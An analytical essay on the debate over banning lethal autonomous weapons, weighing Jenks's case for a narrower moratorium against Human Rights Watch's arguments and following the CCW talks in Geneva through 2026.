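Human Rights Watch made the general version of this point in its reply to critics who expect technology to solve the problem. It agreed that sensors will improve, but said they will not by themselves read intentions, such as a soldier's wish to surrender. It wrote that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found", and quoted a 2011 article in *The Economist* that said artificial intelligence "always seems just a few years away". Progress in AI has made that remark look dated, but has not shown that a weapon can recognise a surrender in a street battle, which is harder than recognising one in a photograph.

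Jenks overstated what his opponents believe. He wrote that those who want a ban are in effect claiming a "0% chance" that a machine could ever use force more effectively and discriminately than a human. Human Rights Watch had called it highly unlikely that technology would meet the legal standards, but admitted that future capabilities were uncertain. Jenks himself claimed only that better machines are "at least possible". Both statements can be true, so the disagreement is over what to do about a benefit that may never arrive.

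Greater accuracy would not satisfy every supporter of a ban. The swarms Russell described in 2015 are dangerous because they hit the people they aim at, and he came to regard the early emphasis on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake" (Russell, 2022).

### Compassion

Human Rights Watch conceded that there is "some merit" in the argument that fear and anger lead soldiers to kill people they should not, and that a machine has neither. It answered that machines also lack compassion and the reluctance to kill, both of which protect civilians. Its main authority was Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote that people resist killing others so intensely that some soldiers die before they can overcome it. Human Rights Watch thought it "reasonable to assume" that this resistance is even stronger when the target is a civilian or a wounded or surrendering soldier.

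The evidence for this is weaker than the confident wording suggests. Grossman relied heavily on the claim of S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, that most riflemen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the data to support it. Human Rights Watch also assumes, as its own phrase indicates, that soldiers' reluctance to kill enemy soldiers extends to civilians.

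Compassion is also more likely to restrain soldiers who can see the people they might harm. A guard who watches a family approach a checkpoint can hesitate, which may save them. The Iraqi soldiers in Jenks's story could not see the people their bullets might hit, so compassion had little chance to restrain them. Each side has picked the kind of encounter that favours it. The case for machines is stronger in a firefight against an unseen enemy, while the case for humans is stronger where a soldier can see the person in front of him and has time to think.

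The argument about emotion is stronger when it concerns whether soldiers will obey orders. Jenks approvingly cited Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, who observed that autonomous weapons killed nobody in the Second World War, Rwanda or Cambodia and that "mankind did that all on its own". Those killings show how little compassion can do to prevent atrocities, but they required large numbers of people to take part. Human Rights Watch argued that even hardened troops may eventually turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about this. Wittes's examples cannot show that such a leader would kill fewer people.

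*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, revives a related warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and the philosopher Günther Anders that handing killing over to technical systems would lead to more of it. For example, soldiers might make 10 wrongful attacks in every 100 and machines only 5. But if an army attacks three times as often because machines are easy to use, wrongful attacks would rise from 10 to 15. Jenks compared soldiers and machines only within a single firefight, so his argument does not address this possibility.

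### Prediction and precaution

Jenks's second reason for opposing an early ban was that people are bad at foreseeing how weapons will develop. In 1899, fifteen years before the First World War, governments tried to ban the next terrible weapon in advance. Jenks wrote that they banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, rather than the tank, the machine gun, the aeroplane or chemical weapons.

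Jenks got the history wrong. The balloon declaration, which delegates adopted at the same Hague conference that produced the Martens Clause, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which included bombing from aeroplanes. Another declaration from that conference prohibited projectiles designed solely to spread asphyxiating gas. The delegates therefore foresaw two of the horrors on Jenks's list, but they failed to prevent them. The balloon declaration ran for only five years, several major powers stayed out of its renewal in 1907, and the armies of the First World War used both bombs and gas. The episode is poor evidence that nobody can predict weapons, but better evidence for Jenks's separate belief that such bans are futile.

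Human Rights Watch, by contrast, treated uncertainty as a reason for a ban. If development continues, it argued, armies may send autonomous weapons into situations that the software cannot handle, and engineers will learn of the faults only after civilians or friendly troops have died. It appealed to the precautionary principle, which governments had endorsed for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. Human Rights Watch considered a ban cost-effective because negotiating and implementing a treaty would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

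That calculation leaves out Jenks's concern that, if autonomous weapons would spare civilians, a ban would lead to the deaths of those they would have spared. An appeal to caution alone cannot show which risk is greater. Human Rights Watch makes a better argument when it warns that states rarely give up a technology after investing heavily in it. States can relax a mistaken ban more easily than they can recall a weapon that many armies own. This favours acting early, provided that the chance of a large benefit is small or remote. Jenks gave no estimate of that chance, but he needs one to get from "possible" to an obligation to keep developing the technology.

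Combat has not yet shown whether machines would do better than soldiers. The ICRC (2026) reported that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Success in those conditions is little evidence of how a machine would compare with a frightened patrol in Mosul. The ICRC also described a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where armies may use such weapons and against which targets. If that trend continues, armies may eventually learn whether Jenks's hope was justified, but they will do so by using the weapons among civilians, which Human Rights Watch wanted a ban to prevent.

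## Jenks's narrower moratorium and what states did in Geneva

Jenks opposed any ban on autonomous weapons in June 2014. By November 2015 he was proposing a narrower ban, limited to weapons that attack people. Leading advocates later called for banning these weapons too, but as one part of a much broader treaty. States meeting in Geneva have not agreed to either proposal.

### The Kellogg-Briand comparison

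In his 2014 essay, Jenks compared the proposed ban to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Eleven years later, several of the first signatories were fighting the Second World War. Jenks added that the pact had taken up time and resources that governments could have spent understanding what caused the First World War. He expected a ban on autonomous weapons to be equally futile and wasteful.

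The comparison is strained because the pact asked states to give up war altogether, whereas a weapons treaty asks them to give up only one means of fighting. The pact also had some effect, since the judges at Nuremberg relied on it when they convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. Governments find a ban hardest to keep when they expect to need the weapon, so Jenks could find better support in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia.

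Jenks also wrote that the international community had already "rejected" the ban at the first experts' meeting in May 2014, since only Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan, out of 117 states parties, had called for one. The Campaign's list shows five supporters by the end of that meeting, which adds Cuba and the Holy See. Very few states supported a ban by either count. But the meeting was an informal exchange of views with no power to adopt or reject anything, and most governments had not yet taken a position.

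He also cited Nils Melzer and Marco Sassòli, two lawyers who had worked for the ICRC. By his account, they were agnostic about the weapons because nobody can credibly judge the legality of a weapon that does not yet exist. His main argument, though, was that armies had used autonomous weapons for decades. Both claims can be true only if the old defensive systems differ in some important way from the weapons people worry about. A year later Jenks said what he thought the difference was.

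### A moratorium on weapons that target people

The University of Oxford's announcement of Jenks's 2015 seminar said he would suggest narrowing the ban to systems "whose primary use is to target personnel". In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016), he proposed a moratorium on weapons designed primarily to kill people. A moratorium suits his views better than a ban, because states can lift it if machines turn out to spare civilians. Heyns's 2013 call for moratoria was broader, covering all lethal autonomous robots.

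Jenks thought states could accept this line because most of the autonomous weapons they already owned were defensive and attacked objects. They could keep the Phalanx and the Patriot, and would give up weapons that few of them had. He told Inverse that a more focused definition might make a ban more appealing. Even if it didn't, it would make it harder for a government to stay out without revealing what it intended to build.

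The Mine Ban Treaty is a good precedent for such a line. It prohibits anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, and more than 160 states have joined it. Jenks's moratorium would still cover some existing weapons, such as border sentry guns that can fire at people unaided, but far fewer than a ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets.

A missile interceptor would clearly be exempt from the moratorium because it destroys an object with nobody inside. The moratorium would just as clearly cover a drone that searches camera images for human figures and dives at them, since its makers designed it to kill people.

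A drone that hunts crewed vehicles is a harder case. Its software looks for the shape or heat of a tank or truck, so in one sense it attacks an object, but it will usually kill the crew. Jenks's wording seems to allow it. Anyone who accepts Docherty's argument from dignity may find this arbitrary, since the crew die by a machine's decision just as a soldier on foot would.

The distinction makes more sense as a way to limit mistaken attacks. A tank is a military object, and the people in it are almost always combatants. A human figure may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, and the weapon has to distinguish between them. Trucks pose a similar problem because civilians drive them too. Jenks's distinction therefore matches the danger to civilians only roughly, and a state that adopted it would still need rules about which vehicles a drone may attack and where.

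The word "primarily" is the other weak point, as the landmine negotiations showed. A 1996 CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person sets it off. Campaigners feared that states would keep mines that work against both people and vehicles by declaring vehicles the main target, and the negotiators of the 1997 treaty dropped the word. A drone manufacturer could make the same declaration more easily, because a software update can add people to the list of targets. Without "primarily", the moratorium would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many general-purpose drones, and fewer armies would accept it.

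### The advocates' objections

Wareham told Inverse in early 2017 that partial bans can become "rabbit holes", distractions that negotiators never get out of. Inverse reported that Jenks agreed, which is odd because he had just published a proposal for a partial ban. He may have meant only that long talks can end without a result.

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch raised two further objections to critics in general, without naming Jenks. In reply to the critics' second contention, it noted that the use of cluster munitions had spread beyond the narrow case their defenders described. By that reasoning, an army with thousands of vehicle-hunting drones would be tempted to use them against infantry.

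The eleventh contention was that regulation would be better than a ban. Human Rights Watch replied that an absolute ban is easier to enforce and attaches more stigma to violations. A complete ban is easier to enforce because possession is itself the offence. Under a partial ban, inspectors who find an autonomous drone must also establish what its software is programmed to target.

This is a serious problem for the moratorium, but a broad ban has a similar one. Drones that wait for a human to approve each attack would remain legal under the advocates' proposal, and inspectors would have to establish whether the software could also attack without approval. The objection about misuse is stronger, because Jenks's moratorium would not protect people from an army that used a permitted weapon against them unless it also covered use. The 2015 announcement referred to a weapon's "primary use", and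 the 2016 article referred to its design. A workable rule would probably need to cover both.

In "The Gathering Swarm" (2017), Jenks predicted that states would "assuredly" build offensive autonomous weapons to get past swarms and other improving defences. He wrote that their wide use in direct combat was "a matter of when, not if". He also expected that people who got used to driverless cars and robotic surgery might see the risks of autonomous machines differently. He concluded that an outright ban was unlikely.

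The moratorium could survive the first step in this sequence, because a swarm that overwhelms a ship's guns still attacks a ship. It would be very hard to maintain by the last step, because if autonomous weapons become common in direct combat, armies will want some of them to attack soldiers. Jenks had argued that his line was workable because few states had crossed it, so his forecast implies that it will become less workable the longer it is delayed. Human Rights Watch makes much the same argument for acting before states invest in the technology.

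### Who held up the talks

Jenks blamed the Campaign's vagueness for the lack of progress in Geneva. *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), his account of the April 2016 experts' meeting, written for Just Security with the military lawyer Chris Ford, partly supports him. Delegates spent the largest share of the discussion on autonomy and argued about whether to define the word at all. Several governments wanted a definition or at least a clarification. Among the advocates, a number of civil society organisations opposed defining it for the time being, because they thought seeking consensus on a definition would slow the talks further.

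Governments were no clearer about human control. The United States spoke of "appropriate human judgment", Britain of an "intelligent partnership" between people and computers, and most states used "meaningful human control" without defining it. The meeting's recommendation used a fourth phrase, "appropriate human involvement". Jenks and Ford observed that definitions, human control, accountability and legal reviews of new weapons were the four main issues in 2014 and remained so two years later.

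But they also reported that, in the closing session, a Russian representative said Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the proposed GGE became more than a place for discussion. That amounted to a veto over any treaty negotiated in the CCW, however it defined the weapons it covered.

In December 2016 the CCW's members created the GGE anyway. By early 2017, 19 of the 89 states taking part wanted the same ban as the Campaign, according to Inverse. Jenks suspected that the progress was illusory. He spoke of "willful confusion" among governments that cared more about seeming to pursue an agreement than about reaching one. As an example, which it does not attribute to Jenks, Inverse cites Russia's earlier objection that the talks would be useful only once everyone clearly understood the subject.

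This charge against governments conflicts with his charge against the Campaign. If some states wanted the confusion, a clearer proposal from the advocates would not have ended it. A vague proposal could still have helped those states by giving them a respectable reason to delay. The advocates became more precise from 2019, so what happened afterward could help show whether their vagueness or the states' wish for confusion mattered more.

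### The advocates draw a similar line

In 2019 the British group Article 36 argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, but said this would not be enough on its own. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It recommended restrictions on all others, including limits on what they target, how long they operate and the area they cover.

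The Campaign proposed a similar scheme that year, according to *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic. It asked states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, although Wareham had warned against partial bans in 2017. Some governments proposed similar schemes too. Ten states, led by Latin American members including Argentina and Peru, wanted to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons as well as fully autonomous ones.

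Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives the fullest recent version of the proposal. The proposed treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. It would prohibit those that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulate the rest.

| Weapon | Jenks's moratorium | Human Rights Watch's treaty |
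|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor | Allowed | Allowed if humans keep meaningful control |
| Drone that hunts crewed vehicles | Allowed if vehicles are its primary target | Probably allowed on the same condition |
| Drone that recognises human figures | Suspended | Banned |

The treaty goes further than Jenks did. Its prohibitions would be permanent, it would cover police forces as well as armies, and it would impose duties concerning weapons that he would have left alone. A weapon designed mainly to attack vehicles could still fall under the ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch objects to "target profiles", which are proxies such as weight, heat or sound that a machine uses to identify a person. The objection would apply to a drone that carried such a profile even if it usually attacked trucks.

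In the report, Human Rights Watch also gives up much of the position that Jenks attacked in 2016. It says that weapons with varying degrees of autonomy "have existed for years" and names the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as examples. It had earlier called such systems automatic to keep them outside the ban, but now proposes to regulate them under the treaty. Its account of meaningful human control is also broader than before, and includes predictable behaviour and limits on what a weapon targets, where it operates and for how long. A Phalanx could meet much of that standard even when its crew have no time to approve each shot.

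The resemblance does not show that Jenks influenced anyone. Docherty's argument from dignity had always been about people, and it leads independently to a prohibition on targeting them. The scheme also suits negotiators because it lets states keep their missile defences. Still, by 2021 the advocates were giving a much better answer to Jenks's question about which existing weapons they wanted to ban.

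### From the 2024 vote to December 2026

If vagueness had been the main obstacle, the new scheme should have made a treaty easier to negotiate. It did coincide with much wider support: Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty by 2025, compared with the 19 that wanted a ban in early 2017. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a treaty that regulates most of the weapons is easier to support than one that bans them all. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia among those opposed. The resolution arranged further consultations but did not open treaty negotiations, so it shows broad concern but not agreement on where to draw the line.

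The major military powers hardly changed their objections in the CCW. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reported that in 2021 India, Russia and the United States had said existing IHL was sufficient. The GGE held the last session of its mandate in September 2026. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from Russia and the United States had put an agreement in doubt.

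The Washington Post later described how the United States and Russia had changed the text. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised the Post's account, they forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), another summary, by a reporter for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

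In opposing the deleted requirements, the United States and Russia were resisting a safeguard that both sides of the academic dispute valued. Critics of a ban had relied on predictable, well-designed weapons as the alternative to having humans approve each attack, and Human Rights Watch had come to treat predictability as part of human control. Jenks wrote in 2014 that the Pentagon did not want humans out of the loop and was focused on the legal, ethical and moral issues. The Pentagon's 2023 directive reportedly had rules much like those deleted in Geneva, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The administration had not published the new version by late September.

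In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the weakened text was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them at the CCW's review conference in November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*). If all 98 were CCW members, they would make up more than three-quarters of its 128 members.

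Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account is specific. The majority's starting text was a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By two in the morning on Saturday, the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions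 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report back in 2028.

The wording that Russia refused concerned whether states would make new rules at all, not what counts as an autonomous weapon. This is strong evidence against Jenks's view that the Campaign's vagueness caused the stalemate, at least for the later years, when the advocates had a clearer proposal and most members supported it. His suspicion of governments is better supported. The hybrid documents and unexplained protocols came from the delegations, who needed wording loose enough for everyone to accept.

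Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that some would see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch had already asked for a forum that decides by vote. A majority could adopt a treaty in such a forum without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
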